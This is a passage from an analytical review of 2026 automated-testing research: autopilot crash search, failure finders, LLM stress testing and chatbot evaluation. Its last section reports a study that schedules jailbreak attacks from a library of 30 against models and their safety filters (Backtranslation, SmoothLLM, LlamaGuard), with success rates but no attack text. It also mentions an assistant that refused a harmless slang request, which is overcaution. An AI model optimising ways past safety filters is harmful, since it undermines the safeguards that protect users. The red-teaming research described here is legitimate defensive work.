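Teach-to-Crash had the highest share of scenarios that ended in a collision, but PAFOT reportedly found more collisions per simulated hour. PAFOT's lead was statistically significant in the slower setup but not in the faster one, where its hourly figure varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 69, against 15 for Teach-to-Crash). Ghazal and colleagues suggest that a few PAFOT runs found a region of the grid where a vehicle hits the car almost at once.

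PAFOT's hourly collision figures are hard to reconcile with its other results. In the slower setup, its collisions took 25 seconds on average, so it could find at most 144 per hour (3,600/25) even if every scenario ended in one, but the reported figure is 197. If the fifth of its scenarios without a collision ran for the full minute, the figure should be about 91. The same calculation gives 141 for Teach-to-Crash in that setup, where the paper reports 145, and 42 for ChatScene in the faster setup, which matches the paper. It is less accurate for Teach-to-Crash in the faster setup, where it gives 155 and the paper reports 128. Still, PAFOT's lead may come from a difference in how the experiment counted simulated time, so it is weak evidence that the genetic algorithm is faster.

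The comparison also lacks a random baseline. Even without guidance, the Student's scenarios ended in a collision 92% of the time, so the grid may make collisions easy to produce by keeping the other vehicles close. Sampling cells and speeds at random would show how much of the result is due to the grid. Ghazal and colleagues also don't report computing time or the cost of the language models, so readers can't tell which method takes the least time or money.

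### How varied the collisions were

Teach-to-Crash found an average of 404 "failure clusters" per run, compared with about 245 for each of the other methods. But two collisions count as separate clusters if even one of their 12 instructions differs in its cell or speed band. In the faster setup, Teach-to-Crash had 405 clusters among 409 collisions and ChatScene had 199 among about 201, so for these two methods the cluster count adds little information beyond the collision count. PAFOT's collisions were more repetitive, with about two clusters for every three collisions.

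A second measure compares the scenarios in pairs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no instructions in common). Teach-to-Crash scored 0.547, which means that two of its scenarios share, on average, seven or eight of their 12 instructions. PAFOT's pairs share nine or ten, while randomly drawn pairs would share fewer than one. Teach-to-Crash's scenarios were therefore more varied than PAFOT's but still concentrated on a small part of the grid. Neither measure shows how many different faults in the autopilot caused the collisions.

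### Which collisions the car could have avoided

A collision is poor evidence of a fault in the autopilot if no driver could have prevented it. Ghazal and colleagues label a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The required stopping distance in metres is

d = v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

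where v is the car's speed in metres per second and 6.5 is the assumed maximum braking in metres per second squared. This gives about 57 metres at 60 mph and 37 metres at 48 mph. The researchers chose these thresholds themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

Their headline figure of 60.04% avoidable collisions is the average of 39.80% in the faster setup and 80.27% in the slower one. It implies that a repair team would learn little about the autopilot from about 40% of the collisions, but the average describes neither setup well. Most of the collisions at 60 mph were unavoidable by this test, compared with only a fifth at 48 mph. The shorter stopping distance may explain part of the change, although PAFOT's share stayed at 31%. In the slower setup, ChatScene came within two percentage points of Teach-to-Crash.

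The test may also label too many collisions avoidable. It allows no reaction time, and it counts a rear-end collision on an open road as avoidable because the car that was hit had room to brake, although braking would not have helped. The simulator can exclude rear collisions, but only in some configurations. A planner that looks for an actual escape, like the one in AIProbe, would give stronger evidence that a collision was avoidable. The comparison with PAFOT is uneven because the Student is prompted for avoidable collisions and shown which earlier ones qualified, whereas PAFOT's score ignores avoidability.

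A tester with a fixed number of drives might care most about avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios. Teach-to-Crash produced 37 in the faster setup, compared with 24 for PAFOT and 12 for ChatScene. In the slower setup, Teach-to-Crash produced 73, PAFOT 25 and ChatScene 59.

### What the Teacher contributed

To assess the Teacher's contribution, Ghazal and colleagues compared the scenarios written with its guidance with those the Student wrote alone. Guided scenarios made up 77.7% of all scenarios and 77.3% of collisions in the faster setup, and 89.6% of scenarios and 89.4% of collisions in the slower one. Guided scenarios ended in a collision slightly less often than unguided ones, at 90.8% against 92.6% in the faster setup and 90.3% against 91.8% in the slower one.

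These figures provide no evidence that the Teacher raised the collision rate, but they don't show that it was useless. The program calls the Teacher after weak batches, so guided scenarios may start from a worse position. But a batch that was weak by chance tends to be followed by a better one, which would make the Teacher look more effective than it is. Even when the Student works alone, its input includes the last ten results, many of which may come from guided scenarios, so the Teacher's earlier advice may still affect its output.

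The experiment also can't separate the effect of the Teacher's role from that of its stronger model. Ghazal and colleagues did not run the Student alone for all 45 batches or have the stronger model run the whole search, and they claim no advantage over those alternatives. Another useful control would replace the Teacher's guidance with a randomly chosen instruction, as the random override did in AutoODD's aircraft audit. If collisions were just as frequent and varied, interrupting the search would have been enough.

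### An agent that runs and revises its own code

A Princeton senior thesis, *Triggering the Inevitable* (Girma, 2026), gives a clearer case of feedback making a difference. It examines rare failures in hybrid robotic systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete changes such as switching control modes. The rarest occur about once in 100 million trajectories (complete runs of the robot), if the "108" in the published abstract is 10⁸ with a lost superscript. Random testing would need that many trajectories on average to see one such failure.

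Girma's Agentic Failure Finder receives the documentation of the simulated environment and a specification of the failure. It writes code to trigger the failure, runs it and revises it based on the results. Across three environments and 15 random seeds, the finished code needed an average of 1.00 trajectory to reach a failure, so it succeeded on the first attempt every time. This matched an "Oracle" that could read the system's internal code.

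A language model that had the same specification but could not run and revise its code solved none of the cases in the conveyor-belt environment, where the failure depends on timing. This comparison tests the effect of feedback more directly than Teach-to-Crash does, but the agent also had more attempts, which could explain its better results. To rule that out, a tester could let the model without feedback write as many independent programs as the agent wrote revisions, and keep the best.

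The average of 1.00 leaves out the cost of developing the code. Suppose this takes K trajectories' worth of effort, and another method needs N trajectories for each failure. The agent comes out ahead after n failures only if

K + n < nN, or n > K/(N − 1).

Girma reports that the agent made up for this overhead within one seed on the conveyor belt and within five seeds in an environment called Blocks. A tester who needs only one example of a failure may not make up for it in an environment like Blocks.

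The agent was also given a specification of the failure to produce and documentation on how the environment worked. The result shows that an agent can reach a rare failure that someone has already described, which is useful for checking a suspected hazard or confirming a repair. It doesn't show that the agent would discover a type of failure nobody had thought of.

### Explaining a failure before writing the next test

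A collision alone gives a search controller little information, because the car may have never detected the other vehicle or may have braked too late. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) aims to give the language model an explanation of each failure before it writes new scenarios.

SPHINX gives each video frame from a drive a score for how likely it is to show the cause of a failure:

ρ = λ₁Γ + λ₂U + λ₃Δ

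Γ is the share of the driving model's visual attention that falls outside relevant areas such as lanes and vehicles. U measures how much the model's steering, throttle and braking vary when it processes the same frame several times with small random changes. Δ is the change in those controls since the previous frame, and the λs are weights. A vision-language model then examines the frames around each high score, labels the driving as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and writes a diagnosis. A language model turns the diagnosis into new scenarios, and the driving model trains on them.

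In one case, the driving model kept accelerating although a vehicle was visibly approaching on the wrong side of the road, and it braked only in the last frame. SPHINX diagnosed the failure as hesitation and produced scenarios that required an earlier response. After retraining, the model released the throttle and braked well before the vehicles met.

Do and colleagues tested SPHINX on four driving models and five kinds of dangerous situation. On average, the original models completed 30% of the test scenarios without an infraction. Retraining on scenarios from ChatScene raised this to 50%, compared with 65% for LLM-Attacker, another language-model system, and 90% for SPHINX.

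These figures measure how useful the scenarios were for training, not how many failures each method found. The test set combined scenarios from all three methods, so part of it resembled SPHINX's training material, and the paper does not say whether the researchers kept training scenarios out of the test. The researchers also did not run SPHINX without its explanations, so its advantage could come from the diagnosis or from other parts of the system, such as the checks that reject or repair unsuitable scenarios.

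SPHINX is not strictly a black-box method, because Γ requires access to the driving model's internal representations. A black-box tester could still measure Δ from the controls and estimate U by sending the model slightly altered copies of the same input. Do and colleagues did not test this reduced version, but it would give a language model more information than a record of collisions would.

### Stress-testing language models that drive

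The language model can also be the system under test while a conventional algorithm controls the search. Kochenderfer and co-authors define adaptive stress testing as a search for the most likely path to a failure in a simulation. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models that choose a car's next action.

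They freeze a traffic scene and change how the prompt describes it. The controller can remove any of four kinds of sensor data as long as one remains, which gives 15 combinations. It can also add noise, shuffle the details, remove the worked examples and choose between a cautious and an aggressive driving style. These four two-way choices bring the total to 15 × 2⁴ = 240 prompt settings. The language model under test answers five times at each new setting.

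The controller is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of changes and returns more often to those that have worked well. It receives a reward for each change:

rₖ = U(sₖ₊₁) − U(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the prompt setting after k − 1 changes. U measures how undesirable the answers are, either by how much they disagree or by how badly the chosen actions perform in the simulator. Because U starts at zero, the rewards along a path add up to U at its last setting.

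Chakraborty and colleagues tested three small open models on 20 scenes. When the search explored nearly all of the 240 settings, the models gave more than two different actions in five answers for about 45% of them. When it explored only about 60, the share was still between 41% and 47%, depending on the version. They conclude that the smaller searches are efficient. But 60 settings drawn at random should also include about 45% with such disagreement, so on this measure the tree search did little to concentrate on the uncertain ones. The measure is not exactly what the search tried to maximise, and a longer search would have more results to learn from.

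The space is also small enough to test completely. Testing all 240 settings with five answers each takes 1,200 queries per scene, or 24,000 for 20 scenes, which Chakraborty and colleagues say can cost more than $100. A tester with only a few scenes could run every setting and would not need a search controller. Disagreement between answers is also only a warning sign. A driving model whose answers vary between slowing down and changing lanes may be safe either way, while one that always accelerates into danger shows no disagreement.

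### When execution feedback makes the difference

Feedback can add little when the first tests already succeed. In the faster Teach-to-Crash setup, the unguided Student caused a collision in 92.6% of its scenarios, so even a perfect Teacher could have raised the rate by at most 8%. A Teacher could still have made the collisions more varied or more often avoidable, but Ghazal and colleagues did not measure either effect. On Girma's conveyor belt, by contrast, the one-shot model never succeeded, and the agent could learn from each run whether its timing was off.

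Feedback also helps more when a result points to a cause. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) studies the related task of repairing a robot's control code. A language model found that the robot's vision misjudged depth by 2.5 cm, and it fixed the code within three calls. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, the model identified that the gripper was touching the lower cube but never found a solution. It did not try plausible remedies such as a steeper approach or releasing the cube from slightly higher. More feedback of the same kind might not have helped, because the model had already identified the problem. A search that stalls this way needs new ideas, which could come from a stronger model, a person or a random restart.

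A stagnation rule also needs enough results to detect a real change. When nine in ten scenarios end in a collision, a window of ten tests gives a rough signal. But if only 2% of tests fail, a window of ten will contain no failures 82% of the time, even when the search is going well. The tester would need a window of about 150 tests to expect three failures, or could use a graded score such as miss distance instead. A rule that also counted the tests since the last new failure type could detect when a search keeps finding the same crash.

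## Letting another algorithm steer while the language model writes the tests

In Teach-to-Crash, language models decided what to try next and wrote the scenarios. A tester can instead have a conventional search algorithm choose what to test and use the language model only to turn each choice into a sentence or a question.

### From attributes to a request

STELLAR, the evolutionary system introduced earlier, divides the work this way. For its car-navigation task, Sorokin and colleagues describe each request by 13 features. Some set the content, such as venue type, cuisine and rating. Others set the style, such as politeness or slang, or add typical speech-recognition errors, such as a missing word or a homophone. The features allow about 11.7 million combinations.

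The evolutionary algorithm works on numbers, so the program first converts the features. For values with a natural order, it divides the position in the list, counted from zero, by the number of values. If the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, then 4 becomes 1/4 = 0.25. Values without an order get a numeric label, such as 0 for a hospital, 1 for a bar and 2 for a restaurant. Blending two ratings makes sense, but averaging the labels for a hospital and a restaurant would give 1, the label for a bar. The algorithm therefore copies the value of an unordered feature from one parent or the other.

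Rules then remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop. GPT-4o-mini turns what is left into a request of at most 12 words. For example, it phrases a polite request for an Italian bar rated 4 as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

The assistant's reply receives two scores from 0 to 1. The first is

f₁ = 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P

where a language-model judge rates how relevant the reply is (R), how direct it is (D) and whether it offers a next step (P). The second, f₂, compares the recommended venue with the request and gives the venue type double weight. A test fails if either score is below 0.75, and the lowest-scoring tests are the most likely to survive and breed.

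The weights can hide failures. Suppose a user asks for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and the assistant offers a Chinese restaurant rated 4. If the program divides by the total weight, f₂ is (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75, which passes, although Sorokin and colleagues give this mistake as an example of a failure. If f₁ is also high, the search would count the reply as a success and move away from it.

### More failures or more kinds of failure

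In the original study, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times, and up to 4.3 times, as many failures as the baselines. But random sampling found more kinds of failure on four of the six chatbots in the safety tests. On Mistral 7B, for example, it covered 92% of the groups of similar failures, compared with 82% for STELLAR.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes variety a goal of the search. Its method, STELLAR-D, keeps an archive of the failures found so far and rewards new tests whose text embeddings are far from those in the archive. It also regularly replaces the weakest tests with random new ones. A second version, STELLAR-DS, draws several random candidates for each replacement and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

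The three case studies covered safety prompts for chatbots, car navigation, and spoken commands for car functions such as windows and seat heating. Navigation and car control each had an open-source system and a BMW one, for five systems in total, and varying the underlying language model produced 18 configurations. Each method ran six times per configuration, and each run lasted two hours, or about 900 tests. The paper reports over a million tests in total, but these figures multiply to only about half that.

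The table gives the average number of failures per run and, in brackets, the share of failure groups covered. "Four-way" is a combinatorial method like pairwise testing, but for combinations of four features.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Four-way | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | 207 (50%) | 115 (60%) | 120 (58%) | 83 (61%) | 77 (65%) |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 (75%) | 89 (84%) | 91 (86%) | 48 (85%) | 50 (82%) |
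| Navigation, BMW | 196 (94%) | 143 (98%) | 147 (99%) | 122 (94%) | 125 (94%) |
| Car control, open-source | 90 (47%) | 56 (47%) | 50 (50%) | 57 (28%) | 25 (54%) |

Rewarding variety led STELLAR-DS to find 25% to 45% fewer failures than STELLAR on these four systems, though its coverage was 3 to 11 percentage points higher. Sorokin and colleagues report no significant difference in failure counts on the safety prompts, which is hard to reconcile with their figures. On GPT-4o, for instance, STELLAR averaged 216 failures and STELLAR-D 96, with standard deviations of 17 and 9.

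Guidance made little difference on BMW's car-control system, where random sampling averaged 144 failures, STELLAR-D 149 and STELLAR-DS 147. The four-way method found more failures than both diversified versions in four of the six car-control configurations, so the claim that all guided variants do better "in nearly all configurations" is too strong.

Across all five systems, STELLAR-DS and random sampling tied at 78% coverage, but these percentages come from equal-sized samples of each method's failures. They measure how varied the failures are, not how many types each method had found after two hours. If a system had 20 equally common failure types, 20 failures drawn at random would include about 13 of them, and 40 would include about 17. STELLAR-DS found more failures than random sampling with similar variety, so its full results probably contained more types. It is unclear whether they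 also contained more types than STELLAR's, because STELLAR found more failures than STELLAR-DS but they were less varied. The groups also reflect similar wording, and failures with similar wording may have different causes.

According to a BMW test expert, two of the nine failure types found in BMW's navigation assistant during the original search had not come up in earlier testing: misread place names, and replies that exposed internal search filters to the driver. STELLAR accounted for 83% of the failures of the first type and 60% of the second. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that it is especially good at finding uncommon failures. But STELLAR found most of the failures of nearly every type, with shares ranging from 48% to 91%, so 60% is on the low side.

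When a language model words the test requests, it also introduces failures that may not be real. In one car-control test, the request was to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and the assistant asked whether to set the cabin to 25°C. The study lists this as an unnecessary question, although the request was ambiguous. The assistant failed more clearly when it refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because a safety filter classified the slang as a threat.

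### Splitting the budget with tree search

STELLAR-D balances variety against finding failures through the score it gives each test. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the budget between two kinds of search. Macro steps look for new topics on which a language model makes mistakes, and Micro steps write variations on questions already asked.

ProbeLLM divides its budget using Monte Carlo tree search, which also chose the prompt settings in Chakraborty and colleagues' driving tests. The method is best known from game-playing programs, which build a tree of possible moves, try a continuation from a promising position, and use the result to update the estimate for every move that led there. In ProbeLLM, each node of the tree is a question that the model under test has already answered, and its branches are questions derived from it. In each round, the program starts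 at the root, where it chooses between Macro and Micro, and moves down the tree to a question that has room for another branch. A language model writes a new question from that one, the model under test answers it, and a judge compares the answer with a reference answer. The program then adds one visit to the count for every node on the path, and one failure if the judge finds the answer wrong.

To choose among the branches v below a node u, the program takes the one with the highest value of

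E(v)/N(v) + β√(log N(u)/N(v))

where N counts visits and E counts failures. The first term is the failure rate so far, and the second is a bonus for branches with few visits. Suppose β is 0.5 and a node has 15 visits. Two of these created its two branches, 12 continued down the first branch and produced six failures, and one continued down the second and produced none. The first branch scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74 and the second 0 + 0.82 = 0.82, so the program tries the second again. If that test passes too, the second branch falls to 0.59 and the program returns to the first.

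This rule rewards failures whether or not they are of a new type, so breadth depends on the Macro steps. In these, the program clusters past questions by topic, picks a typical question from each cluster, and prompts the language model for a question different from all of them. The model therefore does some of the steering by choosing which new topic to try. In Micro steps, it has less freedom and changes details such as names or attributes. In both kinds of step, it can search the web and run Python to check the reference answer.

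Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test 12 models, starting from questions in five existing benchmarks and allowing 100 steps for each. The models answered between 31% and 90% of the new questions incorrectly. On Llama-3.1-8B, about 240 failures from the original benchmarks formed four clusters, while about 240 from ProbeLLM formed 19. These counts exclude the 37% of ProbeLLM's cases that fitted no cluster. Each test cost less than ten cents.

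The error rate rose with the depth of the tree on four of the five benchmarks. This could mean that the search gets better at finding where the model is weak, but deeper questions are also often variations on earlier failures, which would raise the rate without revealing anything new. The share of Macro steps had no consistent relationship with the error rate. Huang and colleagues take this as support for letting the program adapt the split, but it is equally consistent with the split hardly mattering. A run with half the steps fixed for each kind would help distinguish these explanations. None of the analyses replaces the tree with a random choice of which question to develop.

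For all four models in that comparison, questions written by Llama-3.3-70B produced higher error rates than questions written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2, for example, was marked wrong on 46% of Llama's questions and 32% of Claude's. A weaker writer may make more mistakes in its reference answers, which would inflate the error rate. Human reviewers judged about 6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers incorrect. When GPT-5.2 answered questions it had written itself, its error rate was 29%, so faulty reference answers could account for about a fifth of those errors.

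### Following errors through Wikipedia

A search can also draw its tests from an existing body of knowledge, which supplies the correct answers. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) searches 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that a model gets wrong. Its method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), assumes that if a model fails on one paragraph, it will probably fail on similar ones.

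The search starts with 40 paragraphs across 13 subject categories. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each, including rephrasings, so that one awkward wording doesn't decide the result. If the model under test gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error". The program retrieves the 50 paragraphs closest in meaning to each source error and draws the next 40 at random from these. It also links each source error to similar ones found in the next round. If the paragraphs that follow from a source error have an average error rate below 50%, the program stops using it as a starting point.

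After 20 rounds and 20,000 questions, SEA had found between 203 and 355 source errors in each of eight models. When Song and colleagues chose paragraphs at random instead of by similarity to past errors, the error rate barely rose over the 20 rounds, so similarity was a useful guide. Dropping unproductive source errors helped further. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the paragraphs they were based on and found every answer correct.

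SEA resembles ProbeLLM with only the Micro steps, because after the first round it searches only near errors it has already found. If the model has a weakness far from anything in the first 40 paragraphs, the search may never reach it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting set affects the results. A tester could reserve part of each batch for random paragraphs, though the search would then find errors at a lower rate.

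### A search that prefers passing tests

Customer-service agents must follow company rules, and their faults often appear where a rule starts to apply. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests these boundaries without seeing the agent's instructions. A language model plays the customer in 24 exploratory conversations, then extracts rules from the agent's replies, such as that all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class. It writes each test from one rule and one of 91 instructions for changing a request, such as leaving out a required detail or setting a number to zero.

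In one domain, 126 rules and 91 instructions gave 11,466 pairs, and a run could try at most 400. Many pairs make no sense. For example, an instruction to set a number to zero can't be applied to a rule about cabin classes. The program picks the rule least similar to those it has already used, and a bandit algorithm called Bayes-UCB picks the instruction. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and learns only about the option it chose. For each instruction, Bayes-UCB estimates how often it yields a usable test and how much reward the tests bring. It then ranks the instructions by an optimistic value of each estimate. On the ninth attempt, for instance, it uses the value that has an estimated 90% chance of being too high. An instruction with few trials has a wide range of plausible values, so it still gets a chance. A penalty for reuse spreads the choices further.

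Unusually, the reward is highest when the agent passes. A pass counts as 1, an unclear result as 0.5 and a failure as 0. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent usually follows its rules, so a failed test is more often due to a faulty test or a mistaken judge than to a real fault in the agent. The reward therefore steers the bandit towards instructions that produce valid tests, though it can also steer it away from instructions that expose real faults. There was no clear sign of that harm in four customer service domains. An expert confirmed a fault in 12 test runs, 10 of which came from pairs that the bandit had helped to choose.

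### Comparisons with a language model in control

*AdaT²* contains the closest comparison with a language model steering alone. In the airline and retail domains, Lin and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna choose the pairs as well as write the tests. The table gives averages over three runs of 50 tests each, calculated from the published differences. A test is valid if everything it expects of the agent follows from the company's rules, and "new boundaries" are those that simpler tests of single rules had missed. Each cell gives the airline result, then the retail result.

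| Who chooses the pair | Attempts needed | Valid tests | New boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (AdaT²) | 52 / 53 | 85% / 79% | 17.8 / 16.6 |
| Language model | 58 / 55 | 71% / 81% | 15.5 / 15.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 52 / 54 | 86% / 81% | 17.1 / 13.6 |
| Fixed ranking, no learning | 55 / 52 | 78% / 81% | 16.5 / 16.9 |
| Random | 75 / 71 | 82% / 79% | 14.5 / 13.9 |

The language model did worse than the bandit in the airline domain and about equally well in retail. The airline gap is uncertain because there were only three runs of each method, and the difference of 14 percentage points in valid tests has a standard deviation of 10. The fixed ranking did nearly as well as the bandit, so most of the saving over random choice came from the initial ranking and little from learning during the search.

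These figures are also weak evidence of how well each method finds faults. Valid tests that the agent failed were rare under every method, and in retail the language model's choices produced slightly more of them per run (1.5) than the bandit's (0.5).

Lin and colleagues also had GPT-6 Luna write tests directly from the exploratory conversations, without the extracted rules or the bandit. When they planted eight faults in each of the same two domains, the full AdaT² suites caught all eight in the airline domain and four in retail, while the direct tests caught six in airline and one in retail. But the AdaT² suites had 576 tests across the two domains, and GPT-6 Luna wrote only 209 because it stopped when it judged that the conversations supported no more. At equal numbers of tests, the direct tests covered at least as many boundaries as AdaT²'s single-rule tests.

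The SEA paper also compares its method with Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), in which a language model decides what to test using only its own knowledge. Across the seven models that both methods could test, ACD found 56 failed tasks and SEA found 1,779 source errors, or 32 times as many. The paper reports a figure of 40.7 because it averages the ratios for the individual models. It also reports a cost per error of $3.60 for ACD and $0.006 for SEA, but it seems to count errors differently for the two methods. SEA's eight runs cost about $345 and produced roughly 61,000 wrong answers, or $0.006 per wrong answer. The cost per source error is about $0.16, so SEA's advantage is closer to 22-fold than to the reported 599-fold. Even that advantage may come more from access to Wikipedia than from the search rule.

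SEA's lead over AutoBencher, which also uses Wikipedia, was smaller. The average error rate was 38% for SEA, at 0.6 cents per error, and 30% for AutoBencher, at 5.4 cents per error. The comparison favours SEA because it searched separately for each model's weaknesses, while all eight models received the same AutoBencher questions.

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with AutoDetect and PAIR, two methods in which language models choose the next attempt. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions for all three, and the average error rates on Llama-3.1-8B were 80% for ProbeLLM, 50% for AutoDetect and 41% for PAIR. However, ProbeLLM's advantage may come from its web search and Python tools or how it generates questions, rather than its tree search. PAIR also keeps revising a prompt until it succeeds, which it eventually did in 90% to 99% of cases, so the unsuccessful attempts along the way lower its error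 rate.

Neither STELLAR study includes a language model that chooses the features. Any claim that evolution would choose them better is therefore an inference from two separate results, STELLAR's lead over random sampling and the narrow searches of language models on optimisation tasks. A direct test would be simple to add. A language model would receive the list of 13 navigation features and the scores so far, then choose the next 20 descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini would still write and judge the requests. The comparison should give both methods the same number of tests as well as the same two hours. Otherwise, a slow language model would lose partly because it ran fewer tests.

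## Choosing the order of a fixed set of adversarial tests

Safety testers often start with a library of existing tests. The library may hold dozens of published methods for getting a chatbot to answer harmful requests, and the testers rerun them on each new model. The controller only has to decide the order. Order matters because running the whole library on every request is expensive, and a test that works on one model may fail on the next, or on the same model behind a safety filter.

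*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measures how much a language model helps in choosing the order of tests. For each of 100 harmful requests, the scheduler can run up to five tests from a library of 30, stopping at the first success. The target models are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. The study also tests GPT-5.2 behind three defences: Backtranslation, which tries to recover the real intent of a disguised request; SmoothLLM, which checks whether the model behaves the same when the prompt changes slightly; and LlamaGuard, a classifier that blocks unsafe exchanges.

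### Four policies

The simplest policy sorts the tests by their success rates on 50 other requests and uses the same order every time. These rates are for the models without a defence.

The second policy has GPT-4o rerank all 30 tests for each request. Its prompt contains the request, the past success rates, a description of the target model and a summary of each test. The instructions tell it to consider first how well a test suits the request and the target, to treat past success as supporting evidence, and to avoid near-duplicates at the top of the ranking. The prompt does not mention the defence.

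The third policy, Thompson sampling, is a bandit algorithm that learns from each result. The fourth uses a formula to move tests up or down GPT-4o's ranking according to their results on earlier requests. GPT-4o is never given those results, so the study does not test whether a language model can learn from them. Austin and colleagues found that language models explore much more after negative rewards than after positive ones, and this design also avoids that bias.

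### One step of Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a Beta distribution for each test, which describes how likely each possible success rate is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape and work roughly as counts of successes and failures. The mean is α/(α + β). For a test with past success rate p, the study starts from

α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1

Before each request, the algorithm draws one random success rate from every test's distribution and runs the tests in order of their draws, highest first. It then updates each test that it ran, with y = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

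α ← α + y and β ← β + (1 − y)

Suppose test A worked on 60% of past requests and test B on 40%. A starts with α = 4 and β = 3, and B with α = 3 and β = 4, so their means are 0.57 and 0.43. The algorithm happens to draw 0.48 for A and 0.55 for B, so it runs B first. B fails, which raises its β to 5 and lowers its mean to 0.38. A then succeeds, which raises its α to 5 and its mean to 0.63. B's chance of going ahead of A has now fallen from 28% to 14%, so the algorithm will still try B first occasionally, but less often as the evidence against it grows.

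The number 5 in the starting values sets how much weight the algorithm gives to past success rates. Those rates come from 50 requests, but the algorithm weights them as if they came from only five. A test that worked on 90% of past requests therefore starts with a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so in a library of 30 tests, the algorithm will often draw a higher number for a weaker test.

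### Results with past data

The table shows the percentage of requests for which a test succeeded on the first attempt and, after the slash, within five attempts.

| Target | Past success rates | GPT-4o's ranking | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
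| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

On DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4-26B, no policy beat plain sorting on either measure. Thompson sampling did worse on the first attempt, probably because its random draws often put a weaker test ahead of one that past data had correctly ranked first. A starting weight above five would have reduced this loss but would also have made the algorithm slower to abandon a bad ranking.

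Past data was a poor guide once LlamaGuard was in place. The test with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the test previously ranked seventh became the most effective. Sorting by past rates succeeded on 19% of requests within five attempts, compared with 77% without a defence. GPT-4o with feedback did best, at 34.6%, ahead of Thompson sampling at 25.4%. This nine-point lead is suggestive but not conclusive. With 100 requests, its standard error is about six percentage points, or somewhat less because both policies faced the same requests.

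GPT-4o's ranking raised first-attempt success against the Backtranslation defence from 12% to 31%, but it is unclear why it helped so much. GPT-4o could not have reasoned about the defence, because its prompt didn't mention it. It may have matched tests to requests well, or almost any change to the old order may have helped, because the defence had made the tests at the top of that order less effective. The researchers could have separated these explanations by shuffling the top few tests at random.

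### Results without past data

The researchers also ran all four policies without past success rates on the three undefended models. Sorting then becomes a random order.

| Target | Random order | GPT-4o's ranking | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 / 83 | 47 / 96 | 78 / 96 | 47 / 97 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18 / 74 | 34 / 82 | 47 / 80 | 50 / 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 / 19 | 20 / 55 | 40 / 64 | 32 / 61 |

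On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling succeeded on the first attempt for 40% of requests, compared with 20% for GPT-4o's ranking and 32% for the combination. The 20-point gap between Thompson sampling and GPT-4o's ranking is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 8-point gap between Thompson sampling and the combination could be. The figures in this table may come from single runs, because they are all whole numbers and averages over several runs of 100 requests usually would not be.

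Feedback was clearly more useful than prior knowledge in these results, but that depends on having enough requests to learn from. Thompson sampling's first choices were guesses, and its 40% is an average over all 100 requests. A tester with only ten requests would probably do better with GPT-4o's ranking.

The combination might have done better with a different formula. It gives each test the score

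(31 − rank) + log((1 + successes)/(1 + failures))

where rank is the test's place in GPT-4o's list. A test that works half the time gets an adjustment of about zero, the same as a test that has never run, so it keeps its place even if a better one is waiting below. This may be why feedback added nothing to GPT-4o's 47% first-attempt rate on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Thompson sampling reached 78%. Even 99 failures without a success lower the score by only 4.6, which is less than five places. A test that GPT-4o always ranks 20th therefore cannot reach the first five within 100 requests, however badly the tests above it do.

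The same rigidity probably made the combination more consistent. When the researchers changed the order of the requests, the combination's success rate within five attempts varied by at most two percentage points, compared with two to eight points for Thompson sampling.

A simpler combination would be to ask the language model once for each test's likely success rate and use its answers as p in Thompson sampling's starting values. Results could then correct a bad guess anywhere in the list. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which the language model supplies the starting beliefs and a lightweight bandit algorithm updates them, though it treats the balance between the two as an open problem.

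### What the ranking costs

On undefended GPT-5.2, GPT-4o used about 11,900 tokens per request to rank the library, while the tests used 2,400 to 3,500. With past data, the combination used nearly six times as many total tokens as Thompson sampling, and its success rate within five attempts was two percentage points higher.

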